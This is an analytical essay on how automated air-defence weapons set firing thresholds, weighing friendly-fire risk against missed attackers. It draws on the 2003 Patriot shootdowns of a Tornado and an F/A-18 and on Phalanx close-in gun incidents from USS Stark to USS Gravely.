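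Repeated observations help this much only if their errors are independent, and the errors in repeated IFF challenges often aren't. Gaver and Jacobs also warned in *Attrition Modeling with Decoys* that the ability to tell real attackers from decoys or civilians may have "a substantial cost in time".

According to the Office of Technology Assessment, a shooter who feels fairly safe will wait until he is sure, while one who feels in immediate danger may want strong evidence that a target is friendly before he holds fire. In American tank exercises, friendly fire became less likely as the range shortened and targets became easier to recognise, but more likely again at very short range, where crews were fighting to survive. Waiting until the last moment gives the people operating a defence the most evidence, but they must then decide under the most pressure.

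### Different thresholds for different targets, places and days

A single threshold would be wrong in almost every situation, because F, L and the chances of a hit all vary. The evidence a weapon should require varies even more, since it also depends on the base rate. Operators enter criteria such as speed limits into these systems, not probabilities, so a speed limit that corresponds to the right threshold on the first day of a war may no longer do so a week later.

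The class of target makes the clearest difference. A ballistic missile's warhead can kill many people, so a low threshold is reasonable for tracks that the system has reliably classified as ballistic missiles. For a high-flying aircraft on a steady course, F may be hundreds of lives, so the threshold should be high. The threshold for small drones is harder to set because L depends heavily on where they come down.

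Public figures from the 2026 war with Iran give a rough estimate of L. Al Amir's *UAE intercepts 12 Iranian missiles, 17 drones in today's attack* reported that by 9 March, 81 drones and two ballistic missiles had landed inside the United Arab Emirates and the attacks had killed four people, or about 0.05 deaths for each weapon that landed. With L at that level, firing on a target that might be a two-person fighter would require a probability of almost 98% that it was an enemy weapon. But Israel National News' *American F-15s were shot down due to mistaken identification* reported that a single Iranian drone strike in Kuwait killed six American service members. With L at 6, the threshold falls to 25%. The Emirati average probably understates the danger, because defenders try hardest to stop weapons heading for people, and it leaves out injuries and damage. Even so, a drone over a crowded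 base clearly calls for different settings than the same drone over empty desert.

The base rate of hostile objects changes during a conflict. The Emirates had detected about 1,700 missiles and drones by 9 March, or roughly 170 a day. Emarat Al Youm's *الدفاعات الجوية الإماراتية تتعامل مع 16 صاروخاً باليستياً و42 طائرةً مسيّرة اليوم* (2026) put the total at 2,343 by 29 March, which implies about 32 a day after 9 March. The comparison is approximate because the first total counts weapons detected and the second counts weapons engaged. If friendly traffic stayed the same, the starting odds that an object was hostile fell about fivefold in three weeks, and a defence should have required evidence about five times as strong before firing.

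Base rates also differ by class of target. Both Emirati tallies list missiles and drones but no crewed aircraft, so even a very large drone attack would be a poor reason to suspect a fast jet. Crews may still suspect one. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that in air-defence exercises, a unit that had just been attacked by "hostile" aircraft was much more likely to judge the next aircraft hostile too. Something similar may have happened over Kuwait, where the three American F-15s went down shortly after the deadly drone strike, according to Israel National News. But CENTCOM says that Iranian aircraft were also attacking, so there was some basis for suspicion, and nobody has published the reasons for firing.

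The Defense Science Board argued in 1996 that rules of engagement cannot be set permanently and should depend on the kind of conflict, whose territory it is in, whether cities full of civilians are nearby, and what equipment allies have. It suggested a few "condition" levels, running from peacetime to full-scale war, each with its own identification requirements. Some officers told the Board that hostile situations short of full-scale war worried them most. In these situations, attackers are rare and civilian traffic continues, so the base rate and F are both reasons to hold fire, but a missed attacker can still sink a ship, so L is a reason to fire.

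### The objection that lives cannot be priced

Many people dislike this reasoning because it compares lives as if they had prices. Part of the objection is practical. *A mathematical framework to optimize ATR systems with non-declarations and sensor fusion (2008)*, a paper on automatic target recognition, describes the consequences of mislabelling hostile and friendly targets as "difficult to quantify". Ralston expected estimates of them to rest largely on commanders' subjective judgement. The objection is also moral, because a defence that shoots down an airliner kills the passengers, whereas one that misses an attacker fails to prevent someone else from killing. Many people consider the first worse even if the same number of people die.

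The standard reply is that every setting implies a ratio of F to L, even if nobody writes it down. A commander who sets a weapon to fire only when a target is at least 80% likely to be hostile is acting as if hitting a friend were four times as bad as missing an attacker. One who holds fire on a target that is 90% likely to be hostile is acting as if the ratio were more than nine. Writing the number down at least lets other people argue with it. Ralston saw this as one of the method's benefits, because the assumptions behind existing rules are often hidden.

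The reply answers the practical objection well, since leaving the numbers out doesn't avoid the choice, but it only partly answers the moral one. A larger F can express the view that killing is worse than failing to save, but no finite F can express the view that risking an airliner is always wrong. Someone who holds that second view has to keep the weapon off whenever an airliner might be in range, since p never quite reaches 100%, and accept the deaths on the ship if an attack comes. Few navies would go that far, and the rest are already weighing deaths on the airliner against deaths on the ship.

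Ralston considered a rule that does not require weighing one kind of error against the other. The system may declare targets hostile only as long as it gives that label to fewer than 1% of friends. But 1% of 41,000 flights is 410 aircraft, so the limit would have to be far stricter, and it is hard to say how strict without asking how many more attackers the system would miss with each further reduction. In his example, keeping both kinds of error below 1% also left the system unable to identify a large share of targets.

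A narrower disagreement is over whether a soldier killed by friendly fire should count for more than one killed by the enemy. The Defense Science Board wanted to minimise total casualties, which it said usually differs from minimising friendly fire. A force that never shoots has no friendly fire, but the enemy can attack it freely. Total losses are lowest somewhere between never shooting and shooting at everything. The Office of Technology Assessment described much the same trade-off, but argued that friendly-fire deaths do extra harm to morale, make soldiers too cautious and strain alliances. Those are reasons to make F larger than the number of people aboard. How much larger is unclear, since the Office's own historical review found no battle that a friendly-fire error had clearly reversed.

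Deaths from holding fire are also harder to see. After the 1991 Gulf War, some people alleged that strict identification rules had let an Iraqi fighter escape and that it later shot down an American jet. The Pentagon thought a surface-to-air missile had more likely shot down the jet. An investigation can usually establish which weapon shot down a friendly aircraft, but rarely what would have happened if a crew had fired sooner. Commanders who learn only from investigations will therefore tend to set F too high relative to L.

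### When the probability itself is unknown

Sometimes nobody can give a sensible value for p. On the first day of a conflict, there are no earlier encounters from which to estimate a base rate, and it may be unclear how often friendly transponders are failing.

Minimax, the simplest worst-case rule, is to choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad, regardless of probability. The worst outcome is a loss of F from firing and L from holding fire. With the earlier figures, a defence following this rule would fire at everything if the friend might be a two-person fighter (2 deaths against 40), and at nothing if it might be an airliner (200 against 40). No IFF reply short of certainty would change either decision, so the rule is a bad one for any defence with useful sensors.

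It is more sensible to put a range on p and see whether the decision changes within it. In the 2003 example, if between 1% and 10% of friends were silent, then between 2% and 0.2% of silent objects were hostile. That is below the 5% threshold, so silence alone was not enough to justify firing, whatever the exact value of p in that range.

If the threshold falls inside the range, it is best to look for more evidence while time allows. After that, a cautious planner can compare the worst expected loss from each action, using the lowest plausible p for firing and the highest for holding fire. Suppose p is between 2% and 20%. Holding fire could lead to 0.20 × 40 = 8 expected deaths. Firing could lead to 0.98 × 2, or about 2, if a friendly target would be a fighter, and 0.98 × 200 = 196 if it would be an airliner. The planner would fire in the first case and hold in the second. This rule is weak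 because it depends on the ends of the range, which are the least certain numbers in it, so anyone worried enough about an attack can raise the upper end until firing looks prudent.

If a computer reports only "60% hostile", operators can't tell whether the figure comes from good but balanced evidence or from almost no evidence. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* argues that automated identification should convey uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance to its users. Methods of this kind can leave some weight unassigned. They might give 30% to hostile, 20% to friendly and 50% to "could be either", which puts the probability of hostile anywhere from 30% to 80%. With a possible fighter and a 5% threshold, the defence would fire at either end of that range. With a possible airliner and an 83% threshold, it would hold fire at either end, and it would be worth waiting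 for more evidence because a little more could push the upper end past the threshold.

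## Why did Patriot batteries shoot down friendly aircraft in 2003?

Patriot batteries had no general air-defence role in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to the Defense Science Board, their job was to stop ballistic missiles, and they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions. A battery was therefore likely to fire at an aircraft only if it mistook the aircraft for one of these missiles. Each mistake happened once, within a period of less than two weeks, and three airmen died. The Army had accepted a low engagement threshold for both kinds of missile.

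### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem, an air base in Kuwait, and killed both crew members. The aircraft had just begun to descend and was at about 18,000 feet (5.5 km). The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of an RAF board of inquiry, which had access to the wreckage, the aircraft's data recorder and American witness statements.

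The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its display showed an anti-radiation missile heading straight at the battery. The computer had classified the track by comparing its flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply, with stored criteria. These criteria were very broad, covering the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, so a fighter starting its descent towards the base could meet them. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. That would have required changing a setting, without altering the radar or the missiles.

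A Mode 4 reply would have prevented the classification, but the battery challenged the Tornado and got no answer. Ground crew had tested the aircraft's Mode 4 before engine start and found it working, and the navigator checked the switches at the right times during the flight, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any challenge during the mission. The most likely cause was a power-supply failure that did not trigger a cockpit warning. A procedure existed for flying home with a failed IFF, but the airmen could use it only if they knew about the failure. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a television investigation, mentions news accounts that the airmen had forgotten to switch the IFF on. The inquiry concluded that the navigator had not disabled it, accidentally or deliberately.

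The battery had no Mode 1 codes loaded, although all coalition aircraft used that mode in Iraq. The inquiry counted this as a contributory factor, but its importance is hard to judge because a power failure could have disabled Mode 1 too. The codes may have been missing because the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and could not see the wider picture of air traffic. The inquiry thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF if they had seen that picture.

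Planners had also written the return procedures without considering where the Patriot batteries were or where they could fire. The Tornado followed the published speeds and heights, which took it towards a battery that was looking for missiles.

The crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft. But the Army had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had covered generic threats rather than false alarms. Hawley puts the decision time at less than 10 seconds. The two figures may start from different moments, and neither source explains how they were measured. The crew might have had time to call the neighbouring battery in a minute, but almost certainly not in 10 seconds.

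The British inquiry found that the crew had complied with its rules of engagement. It criticised the rules because they could not prevent a battery from firing in self-defence at a misclassified friendly aircraft. CENTCOM's investigators also found that the crew had followed the rules. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a Pentagon news report, records their finding of no negligence and attributes the misidentification to the failed transponder. The British inquiry listed the transponder as one of eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot and the way the Army used it.

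According to the British account, the crew decided to fire and then launched the missile, so the battery apparently did not fire by itself. The crew's approval added little protection because they relied on the computer's label for the aircraft.

### The F-16

Two days later, an American F-16 pilot received a warning that a radar had targeted his aircraft. He assumed the radar was Iraqi and fired a missile at it. The missile hit a Patriot battery's position, according to an account in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on failures of automated systems. Riggs, who was travelling with Patriot troops, saw the explosion and at first thought Iraqi mortars were firing at them.

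The Defense Science Board counted this as the third friendly-fire incident involving Patriot, although this time the battery was the target. The pilot had much the same problem as the Patriot crews. He had good evidence that a radar was tracking him, but not of whose radar it was. Pilots had begun to worry about the batteries. After the Tornado's loss, Navy pilot Lieutenant Nathan White wrote in an email home about "steering clear of the Patriot batteries".

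### The F/A-18

White was flying one of two F/A-18s returning from Baghdad shortly after midnight on 2 April. They passed near Karbala, where the Army had positioned Patriots because it expected missile attacks, possibly with chemical warheads. According to CNA (2018), a research organisation that analyses military operations, a radar aircraft was tracking the two jets and reporting them as friendly, but Patriot was tracking them as unknown and did not match its own tracks to those reports.

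One battery then reported an incoming ballistic missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile and concluded that it was one of the targets. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes CENTCOM's summary of the investigation, in which the two batteries and their command centre became "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". They treated the second report as confirmation, but both reports came from the same type of radar and software in the same area, so they could share a fault.

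By this time the batteries were using the combination of settings described in the first section. After the Tornado's loss, commanders had put the launchers on standby because they wanted a second look before any launch. They had left the batteries in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, hoping to keep the speed of automatic fire.

The tactical director, the officer in charge of engagements at the battalion's command centre, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. A battery fired as soon as a launcher became ready, killing White.

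Some accounts describe the order differently. The Washington Post reports that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. *AI and Autonomy in War* (Lewis, 2018) says that the operator approved the engagement. An earlier paper by Lewis, published by CNA in March 2018, instead describes an order to change the launchers' setting, followed by automatic fire a few seconds later. Unnamed Army sources gave Riggs that version in early 2004.

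Hawley is probably the best source on this point. His project studied documents from the Army's inquiries, and he is the only one of these writers who describes the battery's mode, the effect of the order and what the officer intended. His account also suggests how the others arose. He calls the order "tantamount to an order to engage", which someone summarising the event could easily turn into an order to launch. A recording might have settled the matter, but according to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders was working.

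The accounts also disagree about what the battery was tracking. CNA says Patriot misclassified the aircraft itself. According to Hawley, electromagnetic interference between radars produced a track of a ballistic missile that did not exist, and the interceptor flew to where the missile should have been, switched on its own seeker, found the F/A-18 and hit it. If Hawley is right, nobody aimed at White's aircraft, and correctly identifying it on the radar might not have saved it, because the crew needed to find out whether the ballistic missile existed.

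Operators could check a track by pressing a tab on the display to see more data, including whether it was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. Riggs's sources told him that the battery near Karbala launched its missiles before anyone had looked at this data. Officers at another battery, about 100 miles further south, saw the second F/A-18's track change from unknown to ballistic missile. They also had orders to launch, but they had more time, waited to examine the flight data and did not fire. The next day, the first battery's screen showed 15 ballistic missiles at once, but its officers no longer trusted the display and held fire.

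These details come from unnamed soldiers and deserve some caution, but Riggs had seen similar false tracks himself. Before the invasion, he was in the battalion's operations centre when a missile symbol appeared and an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told him they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. Riggs also cites an internal Army briefing, accidentally posted online by the Army, which described similar problems at a battery in Jordan before the war. Nobody had told Patriot units in Kuwait about them.

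### What the American investigators blamed

The Defense Science Board blamed poor IFF, the isolation of the batteries and the way the Army operated Patriot. The third criticism is the most relevant to choosing settings. The operating protocol was "largely automatic", and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach made sense for heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for Iraq, where hostile missiles were rare. The Board wanted operators to have more control, which would require new displays, software and training. It also recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft.

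Hawley's study, the Patriot Vigilance project, looked further back for causes. It began after Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In 2004 its staff read the inquiry documents, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train and operate.

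They found that the Army had good reason to expect such errors. Earlier operational tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but developers had not fully corrected the fault, and crews' training and procedures did not include warnings about it. The Army had not tested its assumption that operators would catch the computer's mistakes. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991 had encouraged people to trust it, and the Army often put inexperienced soldiers in key positions. Their training emphasised what the Army's board of inquiry called "rote drills", in which a crew could do well by completing a sequence quickly without asking whether the target made sense. The board concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews trained to such a low standard.

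Hawley was not neutral, since he had warned in 1992 against relying on automatic mode and the shootdowns seemed to prove him right. A chain of causes is also easy to find after an accident, and crews with the same training had successfully engaged real missiles. But the classification faults appeared in tests before the war, so that part of his argument does not depend on hindsight.

The proposed corrections would not have helped equally in both cases:

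| Correction | Would it have saved the Tornado? | Would it have saved the F/A-18? |
|---|---|---|
| A working transponder | Yes, according to the British inquiry | Probably not; none of these accounts blames the jet's transponder |
| Missile criteria based on Iraq's weapons | Probably | Unclear, since Iraq was firing ballistic missiles |
| A shared picture of air traffic | Quite possibly | Only if Patriot had matched its tracks to the friendly reports |
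| Time and training to examine the track | Probably; the classification would have changed | Possibly; officers who checked spared the other jet |

Better IFF was worth having, but it would not have protected the F/A-18. Better checking by crews might have helped in both cases, so Hawley's explanation is the more general one. It was also harder to act on, because the Army would have had to change how it selected, trained and commanded its crews.

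### The nine ballistic missiles

Patriot also did what the Army had sent it to do, engaging all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight clear successes and one probable success, and found that Iraq's ballistic missiles had caused no damage or deaths among coalition forces. According to Boese's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, the batteries did not fire at six other missiles because of where those missiles were expected to land.

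Leaving the batteries off would have been a poor way to prevent the two shootdowns. According to Riggs, Army commanders credited the first interception, on 20 March, with protecting 4,000 soldiers and about 100 helicopters. Nobody knows where that missile would have landed or how many people it would have killed. But if any one of the nine intercepted missiles would have killed more people than the three who died in the shootdowns, Patriot saved more lives than it took.

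The nine successes do not show that crews had to accept the computer's classifications so readily. Nine missiles in 30 days is one every three or four days, so the number of targets would rarely have overwhelmed an operator. But crews had little time for each one, and a crew that examined every track at length might have missed a missile. The Board noted that these missiles were relatively slow and, unlike the Scuds of 1991, did not break up in flight, but it thought they were still fairly demanding targets because of their short range and the need to intercept possible chemical warheads at high altitude. The record is good evidence that Patriot could stop a few such missiles at a time, but much weaker evidence of how it would perform against a large attack.

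### What changed afterwards

After the F/A-18's loss, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, withdrew their authority to fire, even in self-defence. A battery now needed specific approval from outside for each engagement. Hawley considered this impractical against ballistic missiles because there was often too little time to ask. No further missiles came within the batteries' reach, so the rule was never tested in that war. The Air Force still held the authority to fire in 2017.

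The Army's board of inquiry recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director because it thought he had enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch and had not done so. Hawley disagreed. He thought the board was using hindsight to judge people who had done what the Army had taught them. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a news report on CENTCOM's summary, says investigators found violations of standard launch procedures, but the summary gave no details. CENTCOM decided not to discipline anyone.

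The British response concentrated on the silent transponder. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft test its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every way the equipment could fail. With either measure, the Tornado's crew might have learned of the fault in time to use the procedure for aircraft without IFF.

The Army revised Patriot's software and experimented with moving firing decisions from the two operators in a battery's control station to a larger team at battalion headquarters, similar to the team in a warship's combat information centre. Hawley's project helped evaluate the changes in an operational test in 2006. Mistaken engagements like those of 2003, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent" in the test. Crews had attended their training events but had not reached the expected level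 of performance, and the Army's evaluators concluded that the existing training standard did not fully prepare operators for the demands of the new software. These problems were mostly left out of the request to release the software.

By 2017 Hawley thought the most important improvement was that the Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong. The Army had added oversight of engagement decisions. Instructors used cases like those of 2003 and taught operators to question the computer's classification. But the courses were not much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they had become really proficient. In tests of later software, errors like those of 2003 still occurred, especially when events departed from the script. That is worrying because operators are supposed to catch what the software misses in unscripted situations.

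More recent incidents don't show whether the improvements have lasted. Early reports disagreed about whether a Kuwaiti fighter or a ground battery had shot down the three F-15Es in March 2026, and New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* described a "general consensus" that it was a Patriot. Even if a Patriot was responsible, its crew was Kuwaiti, so the case would reveal little about the U.S. Army's training. A headline listed in Defense Mirror's *Kuwaiti Air Defense Shoots Down Three U.S. F-15E Jets in "Friendly Fire"* reports only that Ukraine was investigating in August 2024 whether a Patriot had shot down one of its F-16s.

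A long period without a confirmed error by an American crew would not prove much either. If errors occurred at random and the rate were still one per 20,500 sorties, as in 2003, crews would have about a 5% chance of getting through 61,500 sorties without one. That is one and a half times the friendly traffic of the 2003 war. The comparison would be fair only if the batteries were as free to fire as they were then. While another service has to approve their shots, that restriction, rather than better crews or software, could explain a clean record.

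## What happened when ships left their close-in guns on, and when they left them off?

A ship's close-in gun has a simpler job than Patriot. Phalanx, one such gun, fires only at objects within a few kilometres of the ship, and its computer chooses them almost entirely by how they move. Guns left on have hit other ships, and ships have also been attacked while their guns were off.

### How Phalanx picks a target

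Public descriptions of the gun agree on the main steps:

1. A search radar sweeps the sky and sea around the ship. General Dynamics' *NAVAL PLATFORM SYSTEMS* lists it as a moving-target radar, a type that compares successive echoes and removes those that have not changed, such as echoes from islands.
2. When the search radar detects something approaching at roughly the speed of a missile, it passes the track to a second radar, as Military Machine describes.
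3. The second radar follows the object and measures its closing speed from the change in the frequency of the echo.
4. The computer checks whether the object is getting nearer, whether its speed is within set limits and whether it could hit the ship.
5. If the object passes these tests and the gun is in automatic mode, the gun fires. The computer then assesses whether the target is still a threat.

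The frequency change in the third step is 2v ÷ λ, where v is the closing speed and λ is the radar's wavelength. At a wavelength of 2 cm, an object closing at 300 m/s changes the frequency by 30,000 Hz and a boat closing at 5 m/s changes it by 500 Hz, so the radar can easily tell them apart. According to NavWeaps, an early Phalanx picked out small missile-like targets against nearby islands despite heavy jamming in trials aboard USS Bigelow in 1977.

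A fast aircraft flying low towards the ship is much harder to distinguish from a missile. Suppose a friendly jet returning to a nearby carrier will pass 350 m to one side of the ship. Its passing distance equals its present distance times the sine of the angle between its course and a collision course. At 10 km, that angle is only 2 degrees, and the jet's closing speed is within 0.1% of what it would be on a collision course. At 2 km, the angle is 10 degrees and easy to measure, but a jet at 250 m/s is then eight seconds away. A missile on the same course could also still turn towards the ship.

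Even a perfect measurement of the jet's course would not show whose jet it was. FAS lists fast, low-flying aircraft among the gun's intended targets, so a Phalanx that fires at a friendly one may be working as designed. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* fact sheet, the current version has an electro-optical sensor, added for threats such as small boats. The guns in the cases from 1987 to 1996 did not have this sensor.

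Phalanx does not use IFF, probably in part because it has to work without the ship's other systems, which an attack may already have damaged. IFF would also be of little use against missiles, which carry no transponder and so would never reply. A valid reply could still save a friendly aircraft, but the computer would need time to get the reply and match it to the right track. Ships instead have to protect friendly aircraft by keeping them away from the gun, or by taking the gun out of automatic mode when one comes near.

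### USS Stark, 1987

On the evening of 17 May 1987, the frigate USS Stark was patrolling international waters in the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War, to which the United States was not a party. An Iraqi Mirage jet fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the frigate, apparently mistaking it for an Iranian ship, and 37 of the crew died.

The crew had known about the aircraft for an hour. In the timeline published by the U.S. Naval Institute, a radar plane first reported it at about 20:00, and Stark's own radar detected it 70 miles away at 20:58. At 21:02 the Mirage's radar locked on to the ship for several seconds. A minute later a radar operator asked for permission to send the standard radio warning, and the tactical action officer, who ran the ship's combat information centre, answered, "No, wait." The Mirage turned towards Stark at 21:05 and launched its first missile at 21:07 from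 22.5 nautical miles (42 km) away. A missile flying at 300 m/s would cover that distance in about 139 seconds, which fits the recorded impact at 21:09.

Four minutes is enough time to switch on a gun if someone is there to do it. The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, found that the watch had assumed the Mirage would fly past and was preparing to collect data for a report on the encounter (Department of the Navy, 2018, redacted). The weapons control officer's post was empty when the attack run began. The technician who operated the gun had left the combat information centre on personal business, and the captain was in his cabin. The gun was still in standby when the missiles arrived, and Stark never fired a weapon.

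Accounts of the gun's setting differ. The Naval Institute writes that it was off until about 21:08 and then in standby. The captain, Glenn Brindel, told reporters that he normally kept it in manual mode because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. In the Los Angeles Times' *Stark’s Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*, an unnamed official said that the gun should at least have sounded an alarm in manual mode, and was troubled that it reportedly had not. The missing alarm is easier to explain if the gun was in standby. Sharp's version is probably the most reliable, because his team questioned the officers involved and Navy specialists helped establish which systems had been running.

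It is less certain that automatic mode alone would have saved the ship. Sharp concluded that the combat system could have defended Stark "if properly employed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. But the missiles approached near the edge of the arc that the gun could cover, and the gun was overdue for a calibration check. The Naval Institute thought the gun might have stopped both missiles if the crew had also turned the ship broadside to them. The Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers* notes that the crew did not turn the ship to a heading from which the gun could fire.

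Brindel's concern about friendly aircraft was reasonable. Iraqi jets had flown about 330 such missions in the previous nine months, and they flew over American warships every day. Iraq was almost an ally, and American commanders were anxious not to shoot down one of its pilots by mistake. But his concern applied to aircraft flying low and close to the ship. This Mirage fired from 42 km away, far beyond the gun's range, so a gun switched to automatic at 21:05 would have endangered its pilot only if he had kept coming.

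Three days earlier, the destroyer USS Coontz had handled a similar approach differently. When a Mirage came within 39 miles, the crew asked it to identify itself, turned the ship broadside, put a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff launchers, which release clouds of reflective strips to draw radar-guided missiles away from a ship. These precautions took the crew a few minutes. The Mirage never turned towards Coontz, and nobody fired.

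### A missile and a false alarm, 1991

Early on 25 February 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri was shelling the coast of Kuwait when an Iraqi battery fired two Silkworm anti-ship missiles at it. One fell into the sea. The British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot down the other with a Sea Dart missile, but according to Cox (2021), *H059.1 Desert Storm Part 2 (February 1991)*, the Silkworm had already passed its closest point to Missouri. It had either missed on its own or been drawn aside by jamming or chaff, so the interception, though a real achievement, may not be what saved the battleship.

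Gloucester's air-defence officer, Lieutenant Commander Michael Riley, had to decide whether the echo was a missile or one of the American A-6 bombers returning from raids over the same coast. According to a contemporary Associated Press report, reproduced on the blog Last Stand on Zombie Island, Gloucester fired less than 50 seconds after its radar detected the target. The Navy's daily log, in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Appendix H*, still listed the target as a "possible Silkworm" afterwards and recorded that nobody had picked up any radar emissions from it.

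The psychologist Gary Klein analysed the case in his book *Sources of Power* (1998). Riley had felt almost from the first echoes that the object was a missile, but could not explain why. He thought it had accelerated as it left the coast, yet the radar recording showed no acceleration. Klein argued that the missile flew lower than the bombers, so echoes from the land hid it for longer and it first appeared further out to sea than an aircraft would have. Riley had watched many aircraft cross that coast and could notice the difference without being able to name it.

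This is a plausible account of how an operator can use a cue that isn't in any rule, but it covers only one success, explained after everyone knew the outcome. If an officer had acted on the same feeling and shot down an A-6, people would probably have cited it as an example of poor judgement.

Riley also did not need to be nearly certain. The attack on Stark killed about 18 people per missile, and an A-6 carried a crew of two. With those losses, and equal chances of a hit, the engagement threshold is 2 ÷ (2 + 18), or 10%. Missouri had much thicker armour than Stark, so 18 deaths may be too high an estimate. With five deaths instead, the threshold is still only 29%.

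Missouri's crew switched its four Phalanx guns from standby to automatic during the attack, but none fired, according to The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*. The frigate USS Jarrett, which was escorting the battleship, did not fire its gun at the missile either, because the missile was out of range.

According to The War Zone, Jarrett's gun did fire later that day. The crew of another British destroyer, HMS Exeter, saw smoke from a burning oil well and warned the other ships of a possible missile. Missouri launched chaff, which came down between the battleship and Jarrett. Jarrett's Phalanx, in automatic mode, locked on to the chaff and fired, and some of the rounds hit Missouri.

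The Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents* instead places the burst during the Silkworm attack, when a missile was in the air, whereas in The War Zone's version the gun had nothing to shoot at. The War Zone's version is more convincing because it separates the two alarms, names the ships present at each and draws on video recorded aboard Missouri. Both accounts agree about the automatic mode and the chaff. Nobody was hurt, but Missouri's former executive officer estimated that four rounds had struck the ship, one of which went through a thin bulkhead and a guest cabin.

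The Pentagon called this a malfunction but did not explain it. Chaff soon slows to the speed of the wind, so a gun applying its speed limits correctly should have ignored a settled cloud. It might have locked on to the chaff while the cartridges were still moving fast, in which case the limits were at fault rather than the equipment. Either way, the gun misclassified the chaff, so IFF would not have helped.

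### Two accidents in exercises

On 10 October 1989, the amphibious ship USS El Paso fired its Phalanx at a target drone off the American east coast. The gun hit the drone, then fired at it again as it fell towards the sea. Rounds struck the bridge of another ship, USS Iwo Jima, killing an officer and wounding a sailor.

In this accident, the machine treated a falling wreck as a threat. This is often correct, because a damaged missile can still reach a ship with its warhead and fuel. People were responsible for the fatal mistake, which was to have Iwo Jima in the line of fire during a live shoot. The computer was measuring the target's motion, and it could not have determined from that what was behind the target.

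On 4 June 1996, an American A-6 was towing a target for the Japanese destroyer JS Yugiri in the Pacific when the destroyer's Phalanx gun shot down the aircraft instead. Both airmen ejected and survived. The gun had locked on to the aircraft, which met its criteria at least as well as the target did. Only the gunnery officer could have known that the aircraft was crewed. Investigators blamed the officer for ordering fire before the aircraft was out of range.

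### What the gun is kept for

On 30 January 2024, a cruise missile fired by the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, came within about a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely in the Red Sea. American officials told CNN that the ship's Phalanx had shot it down. American ships there had stopped earlier attacks further out, mostly with missiles.

At 300 m/s, a missile covers its last mile in five or six seconds. An operator could have approved the shot only if he was already watching the track and ready to fire. A gun in standby, with its operator elsewhere, would have been as useless as Stark's. Circumstances also mattered. The Houthis had been attacking ships for weeks, so Gravely's crew had good reason to expect a missile, whereas Stark's crew had watched Iraqi aircraft fly past without incident.

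### Better settings, and their price

In each of the four cases that ended in harm, a different setting might have prevented it:

| Ship whose gun was involved | What would probably have prevented the harm | Cost on other days |
|---|---|---|
| Stark | Automatic from 21:05, with the ship turned so that the gun could fire | Some risk to friendly aircraft flying low and close |
| Jarrett | Consent, or no firing towards Missouri | Lost seconds against a real missile, or one undefended direction |
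| El Paso | No firing towards Iwo Jima | Almost none in an exercise; an undefended direction in war |
| Yugiri | Off until the towing aircraft was out of reach | None in an exercise; in war, friendly aircraft may have to stay nearby |

A veto would hardly have helped on Jarrett, because the gun's quick burst would have ended before the operator could reach the switch. Requiring consent would have prevented the accident if the operator had recognised the chaff, but he had just heard a warning that a missile was coming and might well have approved the shot.

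Blocking fire toward Missouri would have been more dependable. Missouri was 270 m long and two to three miles from Jarrett. At 2.5 nautical miles (4.6 km), it would have covered at most about 3 degrees of the horizon, so with a margin of 5 degrees on each side, the crew would have had to block about 13 degrees, or 4% of the full circle. They would have had to move the blocked sector as the ships moved. A missile could still have come from that direction, but Missouri had four guns of its own, so it would not have been defenceless.

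For Stark, the risk from automatic mode depends mostly on how long it stays on. Leaving the gun in automatic for the whole patrol would have put every low-flying aircraft that came near at some risk, whereas switching it on when a strike aircraft turned towards the ship, and back to standby afterwards, would have limited that risk to minutes. Missouri's crew was able to switch modes during an attack because it had people at their posts, which Stark did not.

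### Accidents and uneventful hours

These cases are a poor sample of how close-in guns behave, because a ship that runs its gun in automatic for a month without firing prompts no inquiry and usually no article. We know that Missouri's guns did not fire while in automatic mode on the morning of 25 February only because a missile happened to fly past and somebody was filming.

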